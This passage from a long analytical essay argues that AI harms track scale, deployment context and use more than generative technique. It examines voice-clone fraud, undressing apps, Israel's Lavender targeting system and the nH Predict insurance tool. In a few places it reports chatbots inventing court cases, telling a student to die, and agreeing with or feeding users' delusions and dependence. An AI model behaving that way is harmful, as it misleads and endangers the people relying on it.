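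Another difficulty is how finely to measure the other features. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a pool shot, an example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon. The balls lie so that if the cue ball sends the eight ball into one corner pocket, the cue ball rolls into the other. If we know only that the balls collided, the two results are still correlated. The correlation disappears once we know the exact angle of the collision, because the angle is enough to predict each result. Similarly, "widely deployed" could cover both a tool with a million users and one with a billion. If most of the billion-user tools were generative, technique would seem to matter among widely deployed tools, even if only the number of users mattered.

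Defenders of premise 3 could abuse this point by claiming that a finer measure would eliminate any gap the researchers found. The fair procedure is to choose the features and measures before counting any harms, and to treat any remaining gap as evidence against the premise until someone finds a measure that eliminates it.

### Scale as an effect of technique

A more interesting objection is that although technique matters little among tools of equal scale and scope, comparing such tools is the wrong comparison. A model trained on all sorts of text can help with almost anything, so a company can offer it to everyone, while a tumor detector is useful mainly to radiologists. If the generative technique gives a tool its scale and scope, comparing only tools that are equal in both hides the main way the technique does harm.

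Reichenbach saw that screening off can come about in two ways, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The first is through a common cause, as when a drop in atmospheric pressure both lowers the mercury in a barometer and brings a storm. Once we know the pressure, the barometer reading doesn't help us predict the storm, and the barometer doesn't cause storms. The second is through a causal chain. Suppose smoking causes lung cancer only by leaving tar in the lungs. Once we know whether someone has tar in their lungs, knowing whether they smoked doesn't change our estimate of their risk, but smoking is still a cause of cancer, through the tar.

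So a technique can still cause harm even if exposure screens it off. Philosophers who define causes by screening off usually allow for this. Salmon, as Papineau (1978) describes the view, counted one event as a cause of another if the two go together statistically and no *prior* factor screens off the connection. Tar comes after smoking, so it doesn't rule out smoking as a cause. Developers usually choose a technique before a tool reaches its public, so exposure often wouldn't rule out the technique either.

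The objection may therefore be right about causes. The table of 200 tools can't show whether it is, because a causal chain and a common cause would produce the same numbers. The generative technique may lead to high exposure, as smoking leads to tar. Or a rush of investment may lead companies both to build generative tools and to push whatever they build onto as many people as possible, in which case technique is more like the barometer. Both explanations are probably partly right.

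Whether banning generative tools would reduce harm depends on which explanation is correct. Suppose a government banned all 100 generative tools and companies replaced them with analytical ones. If technique leads to exposure, only about 20 of the replacements would be high-exposure, and about 12 would be harmful instead of 33. If investment drives both, companies would push the replacements just as hard, 80 would be high-exposure, and the ban would achieve nothing. Suppose instead that the government ignored technique and made companies open their tools to outside checks and limit their reach until they passed. If exposure causes the harm, and these measures brought every tool down to the 5% rate, 10 of the 200 tools would be harmful instead of 45. This would work under either explanation, and people would keep their generative tools.

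When a cause does harm only through one of its effects, policy can act on either, and sometimes it's better to act on the cause. Public health campaigns discourage smoking rather than try to clean tar out of lungs, because smoking reliably leaves tar and the tar is hard to remove. An AI tool's technique seems less reliably tied to its scale and scope, which also seem easier to limit. Some generative tools never leave one laboratory, while TikTok's recommender, an analytical system, has an enormous audience. Companies can also restrict a tool or let outsiders test it without changing how it works. If scale and scope turned out to be impossible to measure or limit, the case for acting on technique would be much stronger.

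### Tools can still carry values

The argument may sound like the old claim that technology is neutral and only its use is good or bad. In *Technology and Neutrality*, Heyndels (2023) quotes the mathematician Hannah Fry, who says GPS was invented to launch nuclear missiles and "now helps deliver pizzas." The philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the claim in more detail in 2014. In Heyndels's reconstruction, Pitt argues that an object can embody moral values only if people can identify those values by investigating the object, and they can't, so technology is necessarily neutral. Pitt takes a value to be someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates that person to act, and materials such as steel and plastic can't endorse anything.

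Heyndels replies that a value is the thing a person endorses, such as fairness, and not the act of endorsing it. A tool is also more than matter, because people make it for a purpose. Investigators can find out what that purpose is and use it to work out what values the tool serves. Pitt holds that technology can never embody values, so a single convincing example is enough to refute the claim. One of the paper's examples, a city bench with spikes to keep homeless people off, seems convincing.

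If Pitt were right, premise 2 would follow, because nothing about a tool would matter morally in itself. But the premise doesn't depend on Pitt's view. A person can believe that the spiked bench embodies hostility toward homeless people and still think that sorting benches into wood and metal is a poor way to find the hostile ones.

Heyndels notes that developers can use the neutrality claim to escape responsibility for what their products do. They can't use the argument about technique in the same way, because they largely decide how widely to release a tool and whether to let outsiders examine it.

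The political theorist Langdon Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) makes the best-known case against the view that technology is neutral. Historians have disputed its most famous example, the claim that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges on Long Island to keep buses, and so poor and Black passengers, away from a public beach. A better example is the mechanical tomato harvester, developed by researchers at the University of California. It cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, so it suited only very large farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had been lost. Nobody seems to have planned this, but Winner still thinks the machine embodies a social order that rewards some people at others' expense.

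The harvester caused damage because of its size and price, and a small, cheap one would have been just as mechanical. Winner adds that electronic sorters, introduced later, changed the machine's effects on wealth and power. Someone who judged farm equipment only by whether it was mechanical would have missed the effects of size, price and sorters.

Winner also makes a stronger claim, that some technologies require a particular kind of politics whatever their design. The clearest case is the atom bomb, which needs a rigid chain of command under any government. If generative AI were like this, premise 2 would be in doubt. Training the very largest models may take so much computing power that a few giant companies will always control them. But that concentration of control would come from the models' size, not from the generative technique, since small image generators run on home computers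 and a company can build an enormous system that only produces scores. Winner was similarly cautious about solar power, which its supporters considered naturally democratic. Winner thought its social effects would depend on the "specific configurations" of the equipment and of the institutions around it.

The historian Melvin Kranzberg made a similar point in *Technology and History* (1986) with what is now known as his first law: "Technology is neither good nor bad; nor is it neutral." Eric Schatzberg, in Schatzberg and Vinsel's *Kranzberg's First and Second Laws* (2018), complains that Kranzberg's discussion hardly makes the law clear, but Kranzberg's main example helps. Western countries banned the insecticide DDT because it threatened birds, fish and eventually people, and they could afford alternatives. India kept using it. According to World Health Organization figures that Kranzberg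 cites, DDT cut malaria there from 100 million cases a year to 15,000, and annual deaths from 750,000 to 1,500. DDT was not neutral, since it killed insects and poisoned food chains wherever people sprayed it. But whether a country was right to use it depended on how much malaria it had and what alternatives it could afford.

DDT is a single chemical, while "generative AI" covers thousands of tools, so a verdict on the whole category should be even harder to reach. *Scientists Need a Positive Vision for AI* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) quotes Kranzberg's law and lists bad uses of AI, including deepfakes and deadlier warfare, alongside good ones, including translation for marginalized sign languages and the prediction of protein structures. Sorting by technique would group the sign-language translator and AlphaFold 3 with deepfakes, and a system that only identifies bombing targets with tumor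 detectors.

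## Harms that depend on producing content

Some harms require a tool that produces content. A tumor detector, for example, can't be used to imitate a grandson's voice in a phone call to his grandmother. People who object to generative AI usually have at least one of six such harms in mind: impersonation, fabricated evidence and citations, synthetic sexual images of real people, large volumes of low-effort submissions, emotional reliance on chatbots, and AI-generated substitutes for the work of people whose work was used for training.

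These harms are a good test of the premise that technique doesn't matter morally in itself. Forging a signature involves writing, but that doesn't make writing wrong. Two questions help show whether generating content is itself wrong or only the means of doing wrong. The first is whether anything objectionable would remain if the same content deceived nobody, was made with consent and didn't replace a person. The second is whether someone could do the same wrong with an analytical tool.

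### Impersonation and false evidence

Voice-cloning software uses a recording of someone speaking to produce speech in which that person seems to read a chosen text aloud. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) examines 35 incidents from 2019 to 2023 that involved synthetic speech. Some anonymous callers used it to report fake bomb threats so that police would close schools, or to get officers to raid innocent people's homes. The residents had not used the software, and the officers it fooled did the damage. Hutiri and colleagues point out that impersonation is often a means to another end, such as swaying an election. It can also be used to get money. The AI Incident Database's *Unknown large language model* page lists a romance scam in which someone posed as an actor, with a reported loss of NZ$375,000.

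When someone makes a hoax call with a cloned voice, the wrong is the deception. A patient who is losing the ability to speak can clone their own voice without deceiving anyone, and a talented mimic can make an equally harmful hoax call without a computer. The software matters because it lets people with no talent for mimicry make these calls cheaply, so more of them will. An analytical tool can't imitate anyone, though it could help a scammer choose whom to call.

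False evidence is similar, but analytical tools produce it too. In November 2026, according to the OECD's incident monitor, the Socialist Party of Galicia in Spain circulated an AI-generated photograph of a rival party's politician, then withdrew it. Chatbots also invent court cases, which some lawyers have cited to judges. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) note in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* that this harm occurs only if the chatbot makes something up and the lawyer fails to check it. A Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases in a divorce claimed not to have known that ChatGPT could make them up.

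On the analytical side, the AI Incident Database records that London police arrested a man near London Bridge in February 2024, reportedly because face recognition software had mistaken him for a suspect. It also records that Yale reportedly used software that detects AI-written text as one factor in investigating a business student's exam. Yale later suspended the student, citing other evidence as well. The student denies cheating and has gone to federal court.

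In both the London arrest and the invented court cases, someone reportedly trusted a machine's output too much. If anything, an invented case is the easier error to catch, because a clerk can look up a case but not whether a detector's score is right.

### Sexual images of real people

Deception explains much less of what is wrong with synthetic sexual images. Li and colleagues cite Ding and Suresh, who argue that such an image can be harmful even if it can be detected. Labeling the image "fake" does little to help a teenager whose classmates are sharing it.

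Sexualizing a person without their consent wrongs them, and the wrong begins when someone makes the image. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026) uses a term for this abuse that covers creating an image without consent, distributing it, and threatening to do either for money. Of the uses of AI, this is where generating content comes closest to being wrong in itself. But an adult who agrees to a synthetic sexual image of themselves isn't wronged in this way, and someone who uses photo-editing software to make one by hand without the subject's consent commits the same wrong as someone who uses AI.

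Analytical tools can also violate sexual privacy. For example, a face-search tool could help a stalker find intimate photographs that a person had posted years ago under another name. That is a related but different wrong, because the photographs are real and the person once chose to take or share them, a choice the victim of a synthetic image never made.

### Floods, reliance and replacement

Several magazines closed their online submission portals after machine-written stories overwhelmed their editors. Li and colleagues call this "overburdening ecosystems", a harm they had not found in earlier lists. It works by shifting effort from the sender to the reader. If a story takes ten seconds to generate and five minutes to reject, one hour of generating stories uses up 30 hours of editors' time.

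Mass submissions became a serious problem for magazines because AI made it easy to generate many different stories. Editors could easily have thrown out 500 copies of the same one. But a writer who openly sends one AI-assisted story to a magazine that welcomes them doesn't flood its editors, and a program that only picks out job openings and sends the same résumé to 500 employers can create the same extra work without generating any text.

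The evidence on emotional reliance is thin. In 499 incidents, Li and colleagues recorded one case of addiction and one of over-reliance, but the databases they used define an incident as a single event, and dependence builds over months. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, writes that reports of delusions brought on by chatbots have risen steadily. Atherton (2025), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes cases in which conversational systems put young people at risk. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, includes manipulation and dependency among the harms it looks for.

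Reliance seems to be wrong when a company encourages it for profit or when it crowds out other people. A video feed can involve both. It can keep a lonely teenager awake until three in the morning by ranking other people's videos, which is an analytical task. Unlike a feed, a chatbot can reply to the user. It can agree with a delusion, add details to it and ask how the user slept, so conversation probably creates a danger that ranking doesn't. Of the six harms, this one seems to have the weakest analytical counterpart.

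The complaint about substitutes combines two wrongs. An image company may take an illustrator's drawings without asking, and it may then sell something that leaves the illustrator with less work. Paying for a license would address only the first wrong, so an illustrator who had agreed to the license might still regret it.

Analytical tools can also be trained on people's work without their consent and then used to replace them. A hospital could train a detector on its radiologists' past diagnoses without asking them, and then employ fewer radiologists. Copyright law may well treat this differently from training an image generator on artists' drawings, since it protects drawings but generally not facts. The radiologists would still have much the same grievance as the artists.

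None of the six harms shows that generating content is wrong in itself. Some do show that the kind of output matters, because a picture of a naked body or a sympathetic reply can hurt someone in ways that a score can't.

### What went wrong in 499 incidents

Li and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on how such harms come about. They combined reports from two public collections, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and manually selected the incidents in which generative AI was at fault. Two of the researchers practiced on a tenth of the reports, coded the rest separately and discussed their disagreements. They labeled each incident with up to two harms and as many causes as applied.

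| Kind of failure | Times coded | Most common cause within it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | making things up (56) |
| Design | 112 | collection and use of data (86) |
| Release | 9 | uses the developer failed to anticipate (6) |

Malicious use contributed to about 40% of the incidents. In another 80 cases, people used generative AI where others expected human work, or didn't disclose that they had used it. Making things up, the failure most closely tied to the technique, contributed to about 11%.

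The causes also differed by type of content. Malicious use was the most common cause for images, video and audio, while for text a common cause was the system making things up. Someone worried about fake videos therefore has a fairly different problem in mind from someone worried about false citations, although both would call the problem "generative AI". Li and colleagues conclude that governance needs to be specific to each application.

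Most incidents harmed people who weren't using the system. Harms such as impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work fell on third parties in all but one case. Only damage to reputation tended to fall on users, such as the lawyers who cited invented cases. Li and colleagues think this weakens accountability, because the people who benefit from a tool have little to lose if it hurts somebody else.

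Some of the numbers are less certain than they look. When a report didn't say whether anyone had been hurt, the researchers assumed the worst. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have their dog put down, the researchers treated this as a mistake that caused the owner serious harm. Malicious use is also hard to distinguish from other misuse. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a separate study of incidents involving children, the distinction between improper and malicious use was among those on which coders agreed least. Li and colleagues call their analysis "strictly correlative" because a news report usually can't establish causation.

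### A different pattern for AI in general

Velázquez and colleagues studied 639 incidents across all kinds of AI in 2024, using language models to sort them. As Li and colleagues describe the results, the vast majority of those incidents harmed the person directly interacting with the system, and most were not malicious. In the incidents Li and colleagues studied, most of the harm fell on people who weren't interacting with the system, and malicious use was the most common cause, though it contributed to fewer than half. They think these contrasts reflect a real difference between generative and traditional AI. Hutiri and colleagues also found that synthetic voices mostly harmed people who weren't using them.

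A later study by the Velázquez group, *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026), fits this explanation. It used a language model to identify which traits of AI systems had led to incidents at work. Over the years, fewer incidents came from systems that were too fast, that is, systems that put speed ahead of things like explanation, and more came from systems that were too imaginative. Incidents in human resources came mostly from too much speed, while those in law came mostly from too much imagination.

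The contrast is probably less sharp than it sounds. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found that incidents across the whole AI Incident Database harmed the public in 39% of cases and users in 35%, with some harming both. Different definitions may explain part of the disagreement. Li and colleagues count people as interacting with a system only if they do so directly and intentionally, which would exclude a pedestrian scanned by a police camera. A study with a looser definition could include that pedestrian, and would then find many more harms to people who interact with AI.

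There are also clear exceptions in both directions. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes two incidents from November 2024 involving Google. The company's Gemini chatbot, a generative tool, hurt its own user when it told a student to die. Changes to its search algorithms, which are analytical tools for ranking pages, hurt third parties when they cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%.

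Even if the difference is real, it wouldn't show which kind of AI is worse, because that depends on how much good and harm each kind does overall. The difference would help in choosing remedies, since laws against fraud and harassment suit deliberate misuse, and testing suits honest errors.

### Incidents without a denominator

Incident counts can't show which kind is worse, because nobody knows how many uses went well. If generative tools caused 400 incidents in 40 billion uses, and analytical tools caused 100 in 1 billion, generative tools would have four times as many incidents but a tenth of the incident rate. Even the rates would leave out how serious each incident was and how much good the tools did in other uses.

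Whether AI incidents appear to be rising or falling depends on the denominator. Booth reports that incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. The OECD finds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true, since AI news has grown enormously. But AI news isn't the right denominator either, because a dull tool that millions of people use every day may hardly appear in it.

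It is also unclear what to count as one incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists this among the unsettled questions, along with how to count harm that one model spreads across many people. A database might record a scoring system that wrongly turned down 10,000 applicants as one incident, and ten fake videos of ten celebrities as ten.

Incident databases also depend on which harms people report. Li and colleagues warn that the databases may contain too many sensational cases that the public easily understands, such as deepfakes, and too few problems that companies find during development or that employees hide from their bosses. Allmendinger and colleagues compared AI incidents with companies' mandatory filings to US securities regulators and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

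Gradual harms are especially easy to miss. Li and colleagues recorded one case of job loss among 499 incidents, which is hardly a believable measure of how much work illustrators, translators and copywriters have lost. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) investigates the limits of incident trackers as evidence on this question. The databases probably understate both the harm generative AI does to artists' incomes and the harm analytical AI does to people who never learn that a score counted against them.

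### Apps that only undress people

Another strong objection to generative AI is that some generators have almost no good use, whereas most of the tools discussed so far can do good as well as harm. The clearest example is an app that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Such tools may be a reason to place some of the blame on the generative category itself.

These apps are easy to use. According to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), people once made such images mainly with face-swapping software that took considerable skill, and diffusion models then made it possible to produce them on a far larger scale. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes websites and bots on the messaging service Telegram where a user uploads a picture and pays with credits. Gibson and colleagues audited 20 such websites in 2024 and, according to Li and colleagues, found that many don't mention the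 consent or age of the person in the photograph.

A ban on apps that undress people in photos would be unusually accurate for a rule. In Schauer's terms, it would hardly be over-inclusive, because very few people would pay to undress a picture of themselves. Condemning such an app doesn't require counting incidents or examining its users first.

The app is objectionable, however, because of its purpose. In the reports that Li and colleagues collected, every undressing tool whose technology was identified used an open-source model such as Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download and modify. People also use Stable Diffusion to draw landscapes and book covers. A clothes shop could use similar image editing to show customers how a coat would look on them, and few people would object if the customers supplied their own pictures.

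Changing the technique makes no moral difference if the purpose stays the same. A company whose staff edited strangers' photographs by hand to make them look nude, for a fee, would deserve the same condemnation as one that used an undressing app. Analytical tools can have indefensible purposes too. A program built only to rank elderly people by how easy they would be to swindle would produce nothing but scores, and it would be as indefensible as the undressing app.

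The developers of the underlying model still bear responsibility when somebody else builds the app. If a powerful image model is free to download, people can turn it into an undressing tool, and closing one app does nothing about the copies already in circulation. Li and colleagues therefore want closer scrutiny of the benefits claimed for open-source models, and mention restricting access and tracking what people build with them. Developers could change how they release models in these ways without giving up the generative technique.

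## Deployment context: what a tool is used for, and on whom

An app that only undresses people has one use, and that use is enough to condemn it. Most AI tools have several, and a tool that does good in one place can do serious harm in another. Five questions bring out most of the differences between those places:

1. What decision follows from the output?
2. Who bears the cost of an error?
3. Does a person really review the output before anyone acts on it?
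4. Can the affected person refuse or appeal?
5. Did anyone test the tool in the setting where people now use it?

The third question is usually the hardest to answer, because organizations with high-stakes tools tend to say that a person makes the final decision, whether or not that person has time to consider it.

### Finding tumors and finding targets

Breast screening software and military targeting software are both analytical in the everyday sense, and they can do much the same job. Both go through a large number of people, most of whom are not relevant to the search, and pick out some for a person to check.

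In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers. Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the standard group. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

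The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That difference could easily be due to chance, since the plausible range ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The result narrowly ruled out a 20% increase, which was the researchers' goal.

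The Israeli army's Lavender system reportedly scores people too. Taylor Kate Woodcock, who studies international law, and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describe it in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org. The software starts from data on a few confirmed militants, such as their movements, communications, payments and family ties. It gives everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely their data resembles the militants'. The army can set a threshold, and everyone above it becomes a target. Rehak calls the method positive-unlabeled learning. The training data includes confirmed militants but no confirmed civilians, so the software has no examples of innocent people whose habits look suspicious.

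For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation in the magazine +972, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. According to them, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks, and the army systematically attacked these people in their homes, usually at night while their families were there. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure that the person was male. The army knew that roughly 10% of the markings were errors. Ynetnews adds that an intelligence unit got this figure by checking a random sample, after which the army approved Lavender's extensive use.

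If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. One officer working full-time could check all 37,000 names in about five weeks at 20 seconds each, but would need 18 years at an hour each.

Lavender's 10% error rate would be very good in breast screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports interim figures from the Swedish trial, in which radiologists in the AI group called back 22 of every 1,000 women for more tests. About 6 of those 22 had cancer, so more than 70% of the callbacks were false alarms. Screening programs accept this because a false alarm usually means another scan, perhaps a biopsy and some frightening days, while a missed cancer can kill. A false alarm from Lavender could kill a man and everyone else in his house, which makes Lavender far more dangerous than the screening tool even though a much smaller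 share of its alarms are false.

| Question | Breast screening in the Swedish trial | Lavender, as the officers described it |
|---|---|---|
| What decision follows? | more tests | an air strike, often on a home |
| Who bears an error? | the woman screened | the person marked, their family and their neighbors |
| Does a person really review the output? | one or two radiologists read every examination | one officer took about 20 seconds per target |
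| Can the affected person refuse or appeal? | yes, by declining screening or further tests | no |
| Did anyone test it in that setting? | yes, in a randomized trial | the army checked a random sample |

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the officers' account. In a reply to the Guardian, they denied using any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist" and called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. In a longer statement (IDF, 2024), updated in October 2026, they say that a trained analyst must identify every target and an authorized intelligence officer must approve it. They say a commander then weighs the expected harm to civilians before deciding whether to strike, and that a person's presence in the database can't be the only reason for targeting them.

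Much of that statement describes what the army's procedures require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of a war, so both could be accurate. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, suggests why reviewers might rush a check that is supposed to be careful. They may trust the machine too readily, they may be under pressure to approve a certain number of targets, and they get tired.

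If the army's account is right in practice as well as on paper, the answer to the third question changes and Lavender is much less alarming. Whether it is AI at all matters less. According to *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), Israel has played the system down by likening it to a glorified Excel sheet, but officers who spent 20 seconds on each name would kill the wrong people even if the names came from an Excel sheet.

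Later evidence mostly supports the officers, although much of it comes from the same journalist. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *'NAZA'*, describe a documentary based on interviews with 24 anonymous soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. They say that in many cases the intended target was not in the house. In The Jerusalem Post's *'NAZA' documentary premieres in Venice with Gaza war claims*, officers say that the words "daddy's home", picked up by a child's phone, would be enough to trigger a strike. The army did not immediately respond to Reuters about the film. Woodcock and Rehak conclude in a June 2026 paper that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of international law, but they too draw on journalists' investigations. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four of the army's digital tools in Gaza use faulty data and inexact approximations.

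Review can also fail when each approval looks reasonable by itself. The Israeli army said it had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days, more than twice as many as in the whole 51-day war of 2014. In the opinion essay *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) argues that when approvals take seconds, a human signature on each strike reveals very little about who is dying or how many. That seems right even if one rejects the essay's wider charge of genocide, because a reviewer who sees one case at a time can't see the total.

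### Cloned voices for patients and for fraud

The same questions separate good and bad uses of a generative technique. In 2024, Card, Wairagkar and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine on a 45-year-old man whose speech had become very hard to understand because of ALS, a disease that gradually paralyzes people. Surgeons implanted electrodes in his brain. When he tried to speak, software turned the signals into words on a screen with about 97% accuracy. A synthetic voice, designed to sound like his own before the illness, then read the words aloud. He used the system for more than 248 hours of conversation.

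A scammer can use the same kind of software to sound like somebody's son. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid report that listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. Listeners recognized a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

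That 80% makes the tool useful to the patient, because a voice his family didn't recognize would be little better than the robotic ones that people with ALS have had for decades. It also makes the tool dangerous to a mother who hears what sounds like her son calling from jail to ask for bail money. Making the voices less lifelike would protect the mother but make the tool less useful to the patient.

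When the patient speaks through his cloned voice, the decision that follows is how his listeners reply. He can see on the screen if the software gets a word wrong, and he chose to have the voice made. In the scam, the decision is whether to make a bank transfer, and neither the mother nor the son agreed to the use of the tool. The second question, about errors, is harder to apply here because the mother loses her money when the software works perfectly. For deliberate misuse, it makes more sense to ask who is harmed when the tool succeeds.

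Fraud that uses synthetic voices is hard to measure. The US Federal Trade Commission counted $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostor scams in 2024, but this total includes scams by email, by text message and by callers who used their own voices. Many victims never report a scam, and some who do won't know that the voice was synthetic.

### A Medicare estimate that became a deadline

The same software can be used in different contexts. nH Predict, the tool for Medicare patients discussed in *AI Snake Oil*, compares a patient who has just left the hospital with records of past patients to estimate how many days of nursing home care the patient will need. A family could use the estimate to plan when to have a bed ready at home, and a private insurer that runs a Medicare plan could use it to decide when to stop paying.

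The health news site STAT reported in 2023 on an 85-year-old woman with a shattered shoulder, for whom the software had predicted a stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, although her medical notes showed that she was in severe pain and couldn't dress herself. STAT also reported that managers at naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, told staff to keep stays within 3% of the prediction, and later within 1%, which is less than five hours on a 20-day stay.

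Even a good estimate does harm when an insurer treats it as a limit. Suppose three patients with similar records need 10, 17 and 24 days of care. The software can't tell them apart, so it predicts the average, 17 days, for all three. That average is correct and would help a nursing home plan its beds. But an insurer that stops paying on day 17 sends the third patient home a week too early, and the first patient's shorter stay doesn't make up for that.

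Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment, and that patients who appealed a denial won more than 90% of the time. The company says the tool only helps plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions. Even if the 90% figure is right, it doesn't show that 90% of all denials were wrong, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But a right to appeal does little for elderly patients who are too sick to use it, and the complaint alleges that only about one patient in 500 appeals. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals, about 18 of them successful, and 9,980 denials that nobody looked at again.

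In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the two claims for breach of contract and breach of good faith continue. The insurance documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The surviving claims therefore depend on who actually made those decisions, which is the third of the five questions, and the court can answer that question without ruling on how accurate nH Predict is.

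Since January 2024, regulators have required private Medicare plans to base coverage decisions on each patient's circumstances. Insurers may still consult an algorithm's estimate, but they can't end someone's care based on it alone. The rule restricts how insurers use the estimate without requiring changes to the software.

### A category based on use

nH Predict belongs to a larger group of tools that Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, define by what people do with them. Narayanan is one of the four authors, and the paper makes a more exact version of the case against predictive AI in *AI Snake Oil*. A system counts as predictive optimization if it meets three conditions:

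- machine learning produces the rule for making decisions
- an organization applies the rule to individual people
- the rule works by predicting something about each person's future

A tool that scores defendants by how likely they are to reoffend meets all three conditions. Storm forecasts fail the second, and tumor detectors fail the third because the tumor is already there. A language model that read job applications and predicted which candidates would perform well would meet all three, even though its technique is generative.

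Wang and colleagues collected 387 news articles, reports and descriptions of data science competitions, found 47 real applications in them, and chose the eight with the most serious consequences. They then drew seven common criticisms from more than 100 papers and checked whether these criticisms applied to the eight applications. Two of them came up earlier: the limits on how well anyone can predict a person's life, and people changing their behavior in response to a score.

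An accurate prediction may not be enough to identify a good decision. Software might correctly predict that a defendant will miss a court date, but if the reason is that the defendant has no car, a bus ticket would work better than jail. A court could use the same prediction to justify either one.

Another problem is that what a developer can measure often isn't what matters. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a program for finding patients who needed extra care actually predicted the cost of their care. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores. nH Predict may have a similar weakness. If insurers cut past stays short, software trained on the records of those stays will predict short stays for new patients.

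Developers often train a system on one population and sell it for use on another. Its errors may affect some groups more than others, and adjusting the software seldom fixes this fully, because the causes lie outside the software. Giving people a real chance to contest a decision takes staff time, and saving staff time is one of the main reasons organizations buy these systems.

From this Wang and colleagues conclude that any use of predictive optimization is illegitimate by default, unless the developer can show how it avoids the flaws. In a later version of the paper, they say the flaws cause predictive optimization "to fail on its own terms", because they undercut the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise. Under this strict presumption, a college that predicts which students are likely to struggle and offers them free tutoring would have to make the same case as a court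 that jails people based on a score.

The definition also leaves out Lavender. Whether someone belongs to a militant group is a fact about the present, so Lavender fails the third condition, as do many systems that look for benefits fraud. Most of the seven criticisms still apply to Lavender. A category based on use is much more informative than one based on technique, but this one still includes some fairly harmless tools and leaves out one of the most dangerous.

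### Misuse that makers can foresee

Judging tools by context may seem to excuse their makers too easily. If the harm lies in how people use a tool, a company can sell voice cloning to anyone who pays and blame the scammers. This is a serious objection, because much misuse is easy to foresee while a company is still designing a tool.

Foreseeable uses are part of the context, and makers have a lot of control over them. In 2025 the nonprofit Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products and found that four had no technical safeguard to confirm that the speaker had agreed to the cloning. One of the others, Descript, made the user record a spoken statement of consent, which a scammer with a clip of somebody's voice from social media would find hard to get around. Since a competitor had such a check, the problem was already known in the industry, and the four companies could have done something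 about it.

But the check also excludes people who have already lost their speech, because they can't read out a statement of consent. They need a clone made from old recordings, which is also what a scammer wants to make. A company could require the spoken statement by default and let a speech clinic vouch for patients who can't give one, but it couldn't get this design right without knowing who would use the tool.

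Hurried approval may have been close to the original idea behind Lavender. Abraham writes about a 2021 book whose author, according to +972, commanded the Israeli intelligence unit 8200. The book calls for a machine that could produce thousands of targets in the heat of a war, and describes a "human bottleneck" both in finding targets and in approving them. It doesn't prove that Lavender's developers had the same aim, but after it was published the army could hardly have been surprised that officers with such a machine would spend less time on each decision.

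naviHealth, the maker of nH Predict, could also foresee much about how the tool would be used. Its customers were insurers, and an insurer saves money whenever a patient goes home early. With the same kind of AI, naviHealth could have reported a range, such as 10 to 24 days, instead of a single figure like 16.6. A range would have been harder to turn into a deadline. The company could also have used its contracts to prohibit anyone from ending a patient's care because of the estimate.

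## Scale: how many people one tool reaches

A doctor who tends to send patients home too early harms some of the patients at one hospital. An insurer that sets deadlines using the same faulty estimate of how long patients need care can repeat the mistake with everyone it covers. The insurer's mistake is worse because it affects more people and because it is uniform, so patients whom the estimate fits badly can't avoid it by finding another doctor.

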